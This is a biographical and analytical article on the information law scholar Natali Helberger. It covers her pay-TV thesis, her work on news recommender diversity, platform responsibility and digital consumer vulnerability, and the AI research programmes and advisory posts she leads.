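# Natali Helberger: career, research and public roles of an information law scholar

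## Legal training and career at the University of Amsterdam

Natali Helberger (born 1970) is a legal scholar who studies how digital technology changes the media, consumer markets and democratic debate, and how the law should respond. Since 1 November 2019 she has been Distinguished University Professor of law and digital technology, with a focus on AI, at the University of Amsterdam. Lawmakers and regulators consult her as an expert in information law, which most rules on platforms, news services and AI now involve. The Reuters Institute's *Natali Helberger*, an undated profile that was online in January 2026, lists the European Commission, the European Parliament, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, national governments and civil society organisations among the bodies she advises. She also sits on the advisory board of the institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

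Information law covers the production, marketing, distribution and use of information. Copyright, media law, telecommunications law, data protection and consumer law developed around separate problems, but a streaming service or search engine falls under several of them at once. Scholars of information law therefore try to treat these matters within one coherent framework, which is how the Institute for Information Law (IViR) at the University of Amsterdam, where Helberger is based, describes its approach. The institute began work in 1986, and the university formally established it in 1989. According to IViR's *About us*, its money comes from the law faculty, Dutch and EU research funders, and studies commissioned by governments and international organisations, so its researchers write for legislators as well as other lawyers.

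### From Berlin to an Amsterdam doctorate

Helberger studied law at the Freie Universität Berlin and took her doctorate in Amsterdam. The Berlin degree appears in Internet Policy Review's *Natali Helberger*, an undated author profile, which also records a stay as visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005. The profile mixes periods. It gives the title she has held since 2019, yet lists as current several European Commission expert groups that her university CV, *Prof. dr. N. (Natali) Helberger*, dates to 2013–2016. (The CV has its own limits, since its list of offices stops at 2021.)

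Helberger received her doctorate on 10 June 2005, according to *prof. mr. dr. N. Helberger, 1970*, her entry in the University of Amsterdam's official register of professors. The entry lists Egbert Dommering as supervisor and Nico van Eijk as assistant supervisor. Kluwer Law International published the thesis as *Controlling Access to Content* (2005).

Helberger's thesis is about pay television and whether European law dealt with it adequately. In the preface, she describes an American company, Subscription Television, Inc., which planned to launch pay-TV in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 1964. Cinema owners who feared for their business formed a Citizens Committee for Free TV, which ran a newspaper advertisement showing a boy in football kit crying in front of a blank screen. The campaign put the company out of business. Helberger treats the episode as a warning that competitors like to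 present their commercial worries as concern for the viewer, and she spends much of the thesis separating the two.

### How conditional access works

Conditional access uses hardware and software to block an electronically transmitted service until an automated check authorises the person requesting it. The thesis describes a simplified pay-TV system of the time, which worked roughly as follows.

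1. The operator encrypts the programme, so that an ordinary television set receives only an unreadable signal.
2. The viewer takes out a subscription and buys, rents or receives a decoder, the set-top box. Name, age and payment details, and sometimes personal interests, go into the operator's customer database.
3. From that record the operator produces a smart card, a plastic card with a microprocessor. It stores what the subscriber has paid for and the keys that decryption requires.
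4. The operator sends the box two kinds of message. One is specific to the subscriber and carries that person's authorisation. The other is specific to the programme and carries the conditions of access together with the "control word", the string of bits that unlocks the signal.
5. The box decrypts the programme only if this subscriber is entitled to this programme.

Film on demand adds a return channel, such as a telephone line, that carries the viewer's request to the operator. The operator can then check payment, age or location for each request.

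In traditional broadcasting, anyone within range who owned a set could watch a programme, and the station earned its money from advertisers or a public fee. With encryption, the viewer becomes a customer with a contract, and the company running the platform decides who sees what and on which terms. European law had trouble classifying such a company because telecommunications law dealt with the transport of signals and broadcasting law with content, while the access control in the set-top box affects both.

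### Competition, free expression and the subscriber

Helberger argues that the real bottleneck in pay television is access to existing subscribers. Suppose platform A has most of the market and its boxes cannot read the signals of newcomer B. Subscribers to A who want to try B have to buy a second box, and either pay for two subscriptions or wait for a contract of twelve to twenty-four months to run out. Programme makers prefer to supply the larger platform, so B has less to offer and viewers have even less reason to switch. The situation in France was similar. Canal+ and TPS used different conditional access systems, and only ABSat, the smallest of the three platforms, had agreed with both of the others to make the systems work together.

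Control over information can also keep viewers from going elsewhere. Platform operators owned most electronic programme guides, the on-screen menus people use to find something to watch, and could make a rival's channels hard to find. In a 2005 footnote, Helberger described a new guide that asked viewers a few playful questions about their mood and then recommended programmes to match. She saw in it an "extraordinary potential for gaining more control over consumer decisions". She turned to the software that selects news for readers much later.

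However, Helberger does not treat every such tie as an abuse. Chicago School economists and lawyers, including Richard Posner, argued that a company that sells its box and subscription together may simply be earning the profit on a position it acquired lawfully. A cheap bundle can also persuade hesitant households to try a new technology. Helberger takes these objections seriously and argues that a bundle threatens competition only if the seller has enough market power, newcomers face real barriers, and shutting them out is profitable.

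Even a competitive market can leave people uninformed, which also raises a concern about freedom of expression. European human rights law gives the media the task of informing the public, and gives the public a right to receive that information. If important events move to encrypted channels, citizens who cannot afford a subscription can no longer watch them. European rules contained two remedies. Member states could list major events that had to remain available on free television, and broadcasters had a right to show short news reports of events to which someone else held exclusive transmission rights. Helberger found both useful but thought they protected people from pay television and did nothing for its subscribers.

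Exclusive rights also produced some strange results across borders. During the 2002 football World Cup, German public broadcasters wanted to show the matches unencrypted on digital satellite. Viewers in Spain could pick up the German channels, so a pay-TV company that had bought the Spanish rights successfully objected.

The users' rights problem was partly an accident of how the law classified services. EU telecommunications law protected telephone customers on matters such as contract terms and price information, but most of those rules excluded services that provided content. A pay-TV subscriber could therefore sign much the same contract as a telephone customer and have weaker rights under it. Helberger found no good reason for the difference.

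Her proposals follow from this. The EU's Access Directive of 2002 singled out conditional access systems and obliged their operators to open them to broadcasters, in principle regardless of how much market power the operator had. She wanted to abolish that special rule. Forced sharing, she argued, can entrench the dominant standard and discourage rivals from building their own, and it may leave one company with even more influence over what the public watches. Pay-TV should instead fall under the more flexible regime for other telecommunications facilities, where regulators first examine the market and then choose a remedy. She also wanted regulators to have four powers on the consumer's side of the market:

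- to require that equipment and services work together;
- to forbid bundles that harm competition;
- to make comparable information about the available services public;
- to supervise prices and contract terms.

She called this a "bottom-up" approach, since it starts from the subscriber's freedom to choose and expects competition between platforms to follow.

The proposal's weak point is Helberger's expectation that digitisation would bring more platforms and more equipment makers. She conceded that competing platforms looked unlikely in smaller countries in the short term, and a subscriber who can leave at any time gains little if there is no other platform to join. She left room for access obligations in settled markets where nobody could reasonably duplicate a facility, so the proposal could still work if her forecast were wrong, though regulators would then need those obligations more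 often than she hoped. Her account of how a gateway works depends much less on the forecast. At the end of the book she applies it to Apple's iTunes, where exclusive content, a proprietary copy-protection system and the iPod could together tie listeners to one shop.

### The chair in information law

Helberger became a senior researcher at IViR in 2006. On 30 September 2013 she took up a chair in information law "with a special focus on the use of information", and according to her CV she joined the institute's board of directors the same year. It is unclear whether she is still on the board. The Reuters Institute's profile calls her a board member, while IViR's *Prof. dr. N. Helberger*, an undated page that was online in July 2026, describes her only as affiliated with the institute.

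Helberger's chair, as described, continued her thesis's focus on people who receive information. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Natali Helberger professor of Information Law* (2013), she was to study how technology and social conditions change the role of information users, and how this affects their rights and obligations. The announcement also emphasized her work with communication scientists, psychologists and economists, whose research she needs to judge whether a rule fits how people behave.

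Helberger gave her inaugural lecture, "Media and users: towards a new balance", on 19 September 2014. By then readers' attention was scarce, and media companies had begun to profile their audiences to offer each person suitable news and advertising. In IViR's advance summary of the lecture, Helberger describes a shift from "public information intermediary to personal information service". She argued that this shift had upset the balance between media and users, and that media companies and regulators in Brussels and The Hague needed a view on reader privacy, editorial integrity and what she called "fair algorithmic media practices".

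Helberger's largest personal grant was on the same theme as the lecture. The European Research Council (ERC) awarded her a Starting Grant for "Profiling and Targeting News Readers", worth 1.5 million euros over five years according to IViR's *ERC grant for Prof. Dr. Natali Helberger*. Her proposal was part of the ERC's 2014 call, and the university dates the award to 2015. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, two postdoctoral researchers in communication science were to study what readers accept and how personalisation affects journalists, and two doctoral students were to examine the law on editorial integrity and on access to information. Helberger was to develop a theory of what personalised media owe a democratic society. The last reporting period ran until 31 May 2021, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*.

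Helberger had begun related work with an earlier grant from the Dutch research council, NWO, studying exposure diversity, the variety of content that people encounter as distinct from the variety on offer. A 2017 conference profile, re:publica's *Prof. Dr. Natali Helberger*, identifies the award as a Veni, NWO's grant for researchers who have recently completed a doctorate. The year is less certain, but OsloMet's *Natali Helberger*, an undated profile apparently from about 2020 or 2021, gives 2005, which would fit the date of her thesis.

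### University professor from 2019

University professors at Amsterdam work for the whole university as well as for a faculty, and the university expects them to start interdisciplinary work. Helberger's appointment completed a group of four such chairs in AI, as the University of Amsterdam's *Fourth AI University Professor appointed* (2019) announced that September. The other three professors were Maarten de Rijke (AI and information retrieval), Ivana Išgum (AI and medical imaging) and Tobias Blanke (humanities and AI). The university wanted the four to strengthen its AI research and teaching over the following five years.

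The university asked Helberger to lead research on the legal implications of AI and automated decision-making, to give technology a larger place in the law school's programmes, and to bring legal expertise to projects elsewhere in the university and beyond. The rector, Karen Maex, cited Helberger's national and international network as a reason for the choice. The post has continued beyond its first five years. The official register shows no end date, and the University of Amsterdam still listed her as holder of the chair in July 2026. Since her appointment, she has co-founded the AI, Media & Democracy Lab and the national research programme AlgoSoc.

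### Academies and honorary doctorate

In the spring of 2019 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) made Helberger a member. In the headline of IViR's *Natali Helberger benoemd tot lid KNAW* (2019), dated 30 April, she compares the appointment to a knighthood. The academy admitted nineteen people that year and had about 550 members in all. It elects members for their scientific performance, according to Leiden University's *Five Leiden researchers elected as members of KNAW* (2019), and they serve for life, according to Maastricht University's *Two UM professors among new KNAW appointees*. Her CV also dates her election to the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities (KHMW) to 2019, and the University of Amsterdam's announcement that September described her as a member of both.

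In November 2024, the Faculty of Management, Economics and Social Sciences at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland awarded Helberger an honorary doctorate on the recommendation of its department of communication and media research. The university cited her influence on the understanding of platforms, algorithmic systems and AI and of their effects on democratic societies, media diversity and public discourse. It also praised her efforts to bring researchers together with politics, business and civil society (University of Fribourg, *Dr. honoris causa*, 2024). IViR's profile of July 2026 mentions no further honour from 2025 or 2026, but it also omits the Fribourg doctorate, so it is weak evidence that she received none.

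## Research on news recommenders, platforms and digital consumers

Helberger's thesis dealt with companies that control who may watch a programme, while most of her later research is about companies that use what they know about a person to choose what that person sees. She has studied this practice in the news, on the large platforms that distribute much of it, and in the apps and online shops that use similar techniques to sell.

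### What exposure diversity is for

Media policy long promoted diversity of supply through rules on ownership and the range of programmes. Such rules do little for a reader whose news site picks ten articles for her out of several hundred. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) therefore look at exposure diversity, the diversity of what people actually select. Critics of personalisation feared "filter bubbles" in which readers see only news they agree with. Helberger and her colleagues leave open whether those fears were justified and ask whether designers could build recommenders that broaden what people read.

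That requires deciding what diversity is for. If it serves individual autonomy, a good recommender offers more options and lets readers adjust the settings, and a designer can check whether readers do so. If it serves public deliberation, readers need to meet opposing arguments, and the designer might measure how often they engage with political views unlike their own. People with an adversarial view of democracy have less faith in consensus. For them, a recommender should promote minority and dissenting voices, even if it stops being neutral.

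Existing recommenders mostly served autonomy, because variety keeps customers from getting bored. Deliberative recommenders existed mainly in experiments, such as one that let a reader interested in Obama ask for articles from both Democratic and Republican sources. The closest thing to an adversarial recommender was software that promotes less popular titles in a large catalogue, which helps minority views only if they are among those titles. There was some demand for more than this, as a majority in a representative Dutch survey of 1,400 people valued being broadly informed. They expected this more of public broadcasters and online news media than of social media.

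### Four democratic recommenders

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) develops these ideas into a typology. She discusses three models at length and a fourth, the critical model, only briefly. Her ERC grant on news personalisation funded the research.

| Model | Values | What the recommender favours |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Autonomy, privacy, dispersed power | What the reader wants, plus the main political issues around elections |
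| Participatory | Inclusion, active citizenship | A proportional picture of the main viewpoints, with background and an engaging tone |
| Deliberative | Tolerance, open-mindedness | Equal space for different viewpoints, in a calm and balanced tone |
| Critical | Attention to marginalised voices | Less popular and deliberately provocative content |

The models differ on what counts as a failure. A liberal can accept a reader who looks only at cat videos, provided she chose them freely and can find political news elsewhere. Helberger suggests that a narrow media diet may be an "expertise bubble" that helps a specialist become more expert. A participatory democrat would want the software to nudge the reader of cat videos towards some political content, but might welcome a bubble in which a marginalised group finds the confidence to speak out. A deliberative democrat sees personalisation as both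 the main danger and the best tool, since software that uses data on a reader's opinions can also show her arguments that are new to her.

Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender. She expects to find liberal recommenders on social media and thinks the deliberative type suits public broadcasters. The market is unlikely to produce the critical type.

*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders draws too heavily on liberal and deliberative theory and often ignores agonism, the view that political conflict is permanent and can be productive. This criticism is only partly fair to Helberger, whose 2018 article with Karppinen and D'Acunto gives agonism equal prominence. It applies better to her 2019 article, in which she gives critical theory only a few paragraphs, citing lack of space.

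### From theory to a number

Engineers need a way to measure open-mindedness before they can optimise a recommender for it. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-authored, proposes five metrics. Calibration compares a reader's recommendations with their known preferences, and fragmentation compares the recommendations different readers receive. Activation measures how emotionally charged the articles are, representation measures the balance of viewpoints, and alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority groups.

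Representation shows how the theory enters the arithmetic. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

Here p is the share a viewpoint should have, q is its share in the reader's list, and the sum runs over all viewpoints. The score is zero when the two shares are equal for every viewpoint.

In an invented example, a news site has 100 articles about closing a city centre to cars, of which 50 support the plan, 25 oppose it and 25 propose a compromise. One reader's list has two supporting articles, four opposing and two proposing a compromise. If the target is proportional, as in the participatory model, the supporting articles contribute 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5, the opposing articles 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) = −0.25, and the compromise articles zero, for a total score of 0.25. Another reader's list has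 four supporting articles and two of each other kind, so it matches the site's proportions and scores zero.

The deliberative model asks for equal shares, so p becomes one third for each viewpoint. Both lists now score about 0.08. The second list was perfect a moment ago and is now no better than the first, although nobody has changed an article in either of them. An editor who asks engineers for "more diversity" has therefore left the main decision to them. (If a list omits a viewpoint altogether, q is zero and the formula breaks down, so programmers usually mix a tiny share of the target into the list's distribution.)

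Calculating a diversity metric is easier than getting software to recognise who holds which opinion in a news article, and the metric can be no more accurate than that classification. For *Diversity of What*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed practitioners at three Dutch public service media organisations and found that their ideas of diversity varied greatly. The researchers doubt that anyone will arrive at a standard definition. The lack of one fits Helberger's typology but makes recommenders harder to compare.

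### Do algorithms narrow the news?

Judith Möller, Damian Trilling, Helberger and Bram van Es tested the fear of filter bubbles in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, published in 2018. They used 21,973 articles from a Dutch broadsheet newspaper and data on 500 of its users to simulate what different kinds of recommender would have suggested. They then compared the results with human editors' choices on several dimensions of diversity, including topic and tone. Every recommender produced a set about as diverse as the editors' selection. Using readers' histories could considerably increase the variety of topics.

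This is good evidence against the idea that personalisation must narrow the news. But all the articles came from one quality newspaper, whose editors had already chosen a varied mix, and a simulation cannot show what happens when software learns from readers' clicks for months.

Later experiments tested how the ranking of social media posts affects users. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, people saw more from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the algorithm had been narrowing their feeds somewhat. They also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of posts on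 X for 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign. Showing users less or more partisan hostility changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the ranking was changed for only ten days, and the result supports Helberger's premise that design choices matter.

A diverse list of recommendations also doesn't help readers who ignore most of it. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a review of 32 articles on news diversity and recommenders, which found that researchers tend to assume that diverse exposure automatically leads to diverse consumption. The reviewers thought this unlikely. Helberger's definition of exposure diversity at least addresses the right question, because it emphasizes what people select, though several of the metrics measure only the list.

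### Is steering readers paternalistic?

In 2013 a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered whether media policy should try to stimulate demand for diverse views, and decided that intervention should be limited to the supply side. Many people share the instinct behind that decision, because what people read shapes what they think, and a recommender that pushes them towards worthy articles seems paternalistic.

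Helberger and colleagues respond with an old distinction in political philosophy between negative liberty, which is freedom from interference, and positive liberty, which is the capacity to direct one's own life. An unrequested article may well infringe negative liberty. But positive liberty requires good options, so someone who wants to read broadly may be freer with a tool that sorts through thousands of articles.

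On its own, this reply would justify far too much, so Helberger and her co-authors add limits taken from Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen's work on nudges. Hansen and Jespersen ask whether a nudge is transparent, and whether it prompts reflection or works on automatic behaviour. A display that shows a reader how one-sided her week's reading was is transparent and makes her think. Adding news categories she did not choose to her default settings is more troubling, even if she can see the change, because people tend to leave defaults alone. Helberger and her co-authors would want her to be able to reset the default, choose another recommendation logic or complain. They rule out hidden manipulation of choices entirely, even for a good aim.

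These limits deal well with the liberal designs and most deliberative ones, but less well with the participatory and critical models, which need somebody to decide what citizens ought to read. Newspaper editors have always done this on the front page, but their readers can buy another paper, which makes it different from a legal duty. The article cites European rules that let states give public service channels prominence in electronic programme guides, the same menus Helberger had examined in her thesis. Helberger, Moeller and Vrijenhoek (2020) addressed the subject for a policy audience in *Diversity by design*, a paper on the Canadian government's website.

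### Who is responsible for what platforms do?

The law can hold a newspaper's editor responsible for what it publishes, but on a social media platform, users write the posts, software ranks them, advertisers fund the service, and governments set some of the rules. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems answerable for it. In *Governing online platforms* (2018), Helberger, Jo Pierson and Thomas Poell argue that lawmakers make the problem worse when they look for one central culprit. They propose four steps towards "cooperative responsibility".

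1. Society decides which public values are at stake in a given field, such as news or transport.
2. Platforms, users, governments and others each accept some responsibility for those values.
3. They settle the division of tasks through public deliberation.
4. They put the result into law, codes of conduct, terms of use and the design of the technology.

Shared responsibility could let the most powerful party shift blame onto the others. A user cannot do much about hateful posts, for example, if the platform gives her no working complaint button. The three authors accept this risk and argue that platforms must design their services so that users can carry out their part. That makes the scheme fairer, but it still depends on whether the platform is willing to cooperate.

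The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their own services, meaning possible large-scale harm to society or fundamental rights. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) report in *Digital Fairness Act* that after three rounds of assessments, the companies had largely avoided discussing the risks of their engagement-based recommenders and had written instead about "bad actors" who post illegal material.

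In *The Political Power of Platforms* (2020), Helberger describes large platforms as political actors in their own right, which hold what German media law calls opinion power (*Meinungsmacht*), the ability to influence how people form their views. When a law tells a platform to remove disinformation, the company in practice decides what counts as disinformation, how to rank disputed claims and whose account to close, so the law may add to the power it was meant to control. Helberger would rather disperse that power and build up counterweights to it.

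Legislators wrote most media concentration law for publishers and broadcasters rather than platforms. *Between the cracks* (2024), by Theresa Seipp, Helberger and colleagues, examines how EU law addresses this gap. The European Media Freedom Act, adopted that year, requires member states to assess whether media mergers would harm pluralism. But a newspaper can come to depend on a platform for readers, advertising income or AI tools without a merger, which is what triggers a review. The DSA covers risks and the Digital Markets Act covers competition, so this kind of dependence can fall outside all three laws.

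The opinion power of platforms is hard to measure. German law presumes that a broadcaster has dominant opinion power once it reaches 30 per cent of the television audience, but nobody has an equally simple figure for a company that publishes little itself and ranks what others publish. Without one, a regulator responsible for dispersing opinion power would have wide discretion over the media, which would also endanger free expression. Helberger has made a strong case that the audience test is incomplete, but she has made less progress on what should replace it.

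### The average consumer and digital vulnerability

EU consumer law judges most sales practices by their effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 adds special protection for groups who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Other consumers are expected to cope if they are given the right information.

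Helberger, Marijn Sax, Joanna Strycharz and Hans-W. Micklitz reject this division in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). A shopping app, for example, could test thousands of versions of its screen and record which offer, at which hour, made a particular customer give in. Her education and caution would give her limited protection, because the company could keep testing until it found a weak moment. Helberger and her co-authors therefore locate digital vulnerability in the relationship between seller and buyer and in the design of the digital environment. All consumers can be exploited, even if only some are being exploited at a given moment.

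Policymakers first encountered the argument in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a 2021 report that Helberger wrote with Orla Lynskey, Micklitz, Peter Rott, Sax and Strycharz for BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations. It describes a "digital asymmetry" between traders and consumers that more information cannot correct, because the trader controls the environment in which the consumer reads it. Albert and colleagues summarise the proposals developed from this analysis in later reports. Under these proposals, exploiting digital asymmetry or vulnerability would breach the trader's duty of professional diligence, lawmakers would extend the blacklist of forbidden practices, and the trader would have to show that a design does not exploit anyone.

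The contrast with existing law narrowed slightly in 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. The case for universal vulnerability is more conceptual than empirical. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at 7.9 billion euros or more a year. That figure shows that the problem is large, but not that everyone is equally exposed to it.

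If everyone is vulnerable, the word may no longer identify the people who most need help, such as a child or a gambler in debt. This would be a serious problem for a scheme that protected people by category. Helberger's proposals mostly regulate the trader's conduct, so a court would not have to sort customers into strong and weak before it could act, and nothing in them prevents extra rules for children. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) argues that legislators should define unfair practices precisely, without referring to vulnerability, and warns in its subtitle of "real privacy costs". A trader who must identify vulnerable people has a reason to collect more data about them. That objection applies much more strongly to group-based rules than to Helberger's proposals, under which the trader has no need to identify anyone. Precise bans are easier to enforce, but companies can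 design around them, so she also wants a general duty.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. In mid-November Parliament and Council had not yet taken positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would apply only twelve months after entry into force.

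Part of the text is close to what Helberger and her co-authors wanted. It forbids traders to deceive or manipulate consumers through the design of their online interfaces, and it blacklists ten deceptive practices. The rules on addictive features are milder. Domínguez de Olazábal explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that companies would largely have to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Helberger's brief with Albert and Sax had asked for a ban on design that structurally subjects users to the provider's commercial interests.

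The proposal widens the old list of vulnerabilities to include any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is less pleased and titles her discussion "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". The wording reaches beyond fixed groups such as the old or the ill, but ordinary tiredness or loneliness, which an app can exploit just as well, may not be grave enough to count.

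The ban on harmful personalised pricing is similarly limited. It protects minors and vulnerable consumers only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that it is dealing with one, and the trader need not collect extra data to find out. The article on personalised advertising also omits a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Commission has adopted several of the remedies Helberger argued for but kept the division between average and vulnerable consumers that she wanted to overcome.

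## Research programmes she leads and her advisory work

Much of Helberger's research on recommenders and consumers needed computer scientists to build tools and communication scientists to study the people who use them. Since 2015 she has brought such researchers together in increasingly large programmes. She leads most of these programmes with Claes de Vreese, a communication scientist who is now university professor of AI and society at the University of Amsterdam.

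Their first joint programme was Information, Communication and the Data Society (ICDS), which studies what data analytics and AI mean for fundamental rights, law and policy. The university funds it as a research priority area. According to IViR, the two have also led a similar programme, Human(e) AI, with Tobias Blanke and Sonja Smets since 2019.

### The AI, Media and Democracy Lab

On 22 February 2021, researchers from both programmes joined two other Amsterdam institutions in the AI, Media and Democracy Lab. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences contributed groups working on design and responsible IT. Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, contributed groups working on data analysis and interactive systems. In its announcement, the University of Amsterdam listed early plans for ways of measuring diversity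 in news recommendation, a study of chatbots in news services, and a dashboard showing how political parties target voters with online advertising.

In January 2022 the Dutch research council, NWO, awarded the Lab 2.1 million euros. It was one of five projects that shared almost 11 million, according to the University of Amsterdam. The Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of government, companies, researchers and civil society groups, also gave the Lab ELSA status, which is for labs that study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI with outside partners. The Lab officially opened on 14 September 2022 at Amsterdam's Eye Film Museum, though it had already been working for a year and a half.

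The partners include the broadcasters RTL, NPO and BBC, the newspaper publisher DPG Media, and the AI lab of Bavaria's public broadcaster. They also include the city of Amsterdam, two Dutch ministries, the Royal Library and the Dutch Media Authority, which supervises broadcasters. Nanda Piersma, a researcher at CWI and the university of applied sciences, described the method to CWI as a "sandbox" in which researchers and partners discuss a problem, model it, build something, test it, and only then put it to use. She contrasted this with research in which application comes last.

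### A committee's question and the Lab's answer

The Lab's best-documented project began with the Steering Committee on Democracy of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The committee needed to know how generative AI might affect public debate and elections, and what its own work should focus on. Thirteen researchers, all but one from Amsterdam, reviewed existing research on journalism, political campaigns and digital infrastructure, then examined how far human rights law and the Council's own instruments dealt with the problems they had found.

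The Lab discussed the study with outsiders at a closed meeting on 28 October 2025, and members of the committee also commented on it. The resulting report, *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), is dated 10 June 2026. It recommends that the Council monitor the use of generative AI in elections, map the dependence of democratic institutions on a few technology companies, and develop guidance on buying AI systems. The committee still has to decide which of these recommendations to adopt.

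The study also shows that the Lab was active in mid-2026, more than four years after the NWO grant. The authors conclude that the Council of Europe, their client, is "particularly well positioned" to promote a more societal view of AI innovation, and nearly all their recommendations would give it more to do. This calls for some caution, since clients like to hear such advice. The advice is plausible for an organisation with a human rights mandate, but a reader might have wanted a comparison with what the EU or national regulators could do better.

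### Independence and "epistemic counter-power"

Helberger and de Vreese say such research can provide "epistemic counter-power". A large platform knows what each user saw, which version of the ranking produced it and how people reacted, while a regulator or journalist usually knows far less and often has to rely on the company's own account. Independent researchers can reduce this advantage by collecting their own evidence and sharing it with people who can act on it. The planned advertising dashboard is a simple example, since a voter who sees one advertisement cannot tell which different message her neighbour received. In 2024 Fabio Votta, Helberger, de Vreese and others published a worldwide map of political microtargeting, which has the same aim on a larger scale.

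This kind of counter-power is vulnerable because researchers often need data, systems or staff time from the organisations they study, and an organisation that dislikes a finding can stop cooperating. The Lab is partly protected because its main grant is public money, its researchers have university posts, and it works with competing broadcasters and publishers, so no single one of them can easily set the agenda. The partners named at the time of the grant included no large technology company.

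But a partner can influence research without paying for it, by bringing some problems to the Lab and keeping others to itself. The Dutch Media Authority is a partner, alongside companies it supervises. Working with both helps researchers understand how a rule works in practice, though it may make them slower to criticise either. In its announcements, the Lab promises co-creation but does not say what happens if a partner objects to publication. Publishing a rule on this would strengthen the Lab's independence more than adding partners would.

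Helberger has held roles connected to the programme that funded her lab. NWO set up the programme with the Dutch AI Coalition and based it partly on a national AI research agenda that Helberger had helped write. She also co-founded the coalition's working group on culture and media, and her university CV lists her as a member of the ELSA Labs steering committee from 2021. She has therefore both influenced the Dutch approach to AI research and benefited from it. Such overlaps are common in a small country with few specialists, and there is no indication that she took part in the decision on her own lab's grant.

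### AlgoSoc

Helberger is scientific director of the larger programme, Public Values in the Algorithmic Society (AlgoSoc). The University of Amsterdam's partners in it are Utrecht University, Erasmus University Rotterdam, Tilburg University and Delft University of Technology. In May 2022 AlgoSoc received 21.3 million euros from Gravitation, a scheme that pays groups of Dutch universities to work together for ten years. The education ministry provides the money and NWO selects the projects. Seven consortia shared just over 142 million euros in that round, according to the University of Amsterdam (2022).

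AlgoSoc studies automated decision-making (the use of software to support or partly replace human decisions) in justice, health and the media. In 2019, before the programme began, Helberger, de Vreese and two colleagues presented a conference paper on how useful, fair and risky people considered automated decisions in the same three fields.

Comparing them makes sense because similar software can do very different kinds of damage. A hospital might use a program to rank patients on a waiting list, a court to estimate whether a suspect will reoffend, and a news site to choose articles. The people affected may all want an explanation and a way to object. But a mistake could leave the patient in pain for months and perhaps put the suspect in jail, while the reader would miss an article. A right to have a human review every decision might be essential in court and pointless on a news site that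 makes millions of selections a day. Lawyers who study only one sector can easily mistake its needs for general principles.

The programme aims to produce governance frameworks, meaning rules and procedures for using such systems, to complement engineers' solutions. IViR's *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society (AlgoSoc)* describes partners outside the universities as providers of cases, data and access to the people who use the systems. The Lab's problem with independence therefore recurs, and is perhaps more serious in a hospital or court, where researchers cannot collect much data from outside. Ten years of guaranteed funding helps, because a team can drop an uncooperative partner and still finish its work.

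AlgoSoc and the Lab also work together. In April 2025 they brought researchers, media representatives and Dutch officials to Amsterdam to discuss what an international report on news media, AI and data governance meant for the Netherlands (AlgoSoc, *Observatory on Information Democracy's report launch*, 2025).

### Advisory posts

Helberger's CV lists several dozen committees and boards, including some whose members elected her and working groups she helped found. The table shows the main ones. Seats are marked as elected only where the CV or the body concerned describes them that way, and other places on official committees are listed as appointments.

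| Body | Role | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Member of three expert groups | 2013–2016 | Appointed |
| Council of Europe, MSI-AUT | Member | 2018–2020 | Elected |
| Council of Europe, MSI-DIG | Chair | 2020–2021 | Elected |
| Council of Europe, MSI-RES | Independent expert, co-author of guidelines | 2022–2023 | Appointed |
| OSCE | Co-chair of a project on media and Big Tech | To 2025 | Informal |
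| Dutch public broadcaster | Member of assessment committee | 2018–2019 | Appointed |
| Dutch AI Coalition | Co-founder of working group | From 2020 | Informal |
| Royal Netherlands Academy (KNAW) | Chair of pandemic committee | From 2021 | Appointed |

The Commission's groups dealt with digital policy in general, the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet) and contracts for cloud computing. Most of what is known about her membership comes from Helberger herself, but the Commission also published a discussion paper that she and L. Verite wrote for the cloud group in 2013. It covers what cloud providers should tell customers before they sign. The subject is close to her thesis, in which she complained that pay-TV subscribers lacked comparable information about prices and terms.

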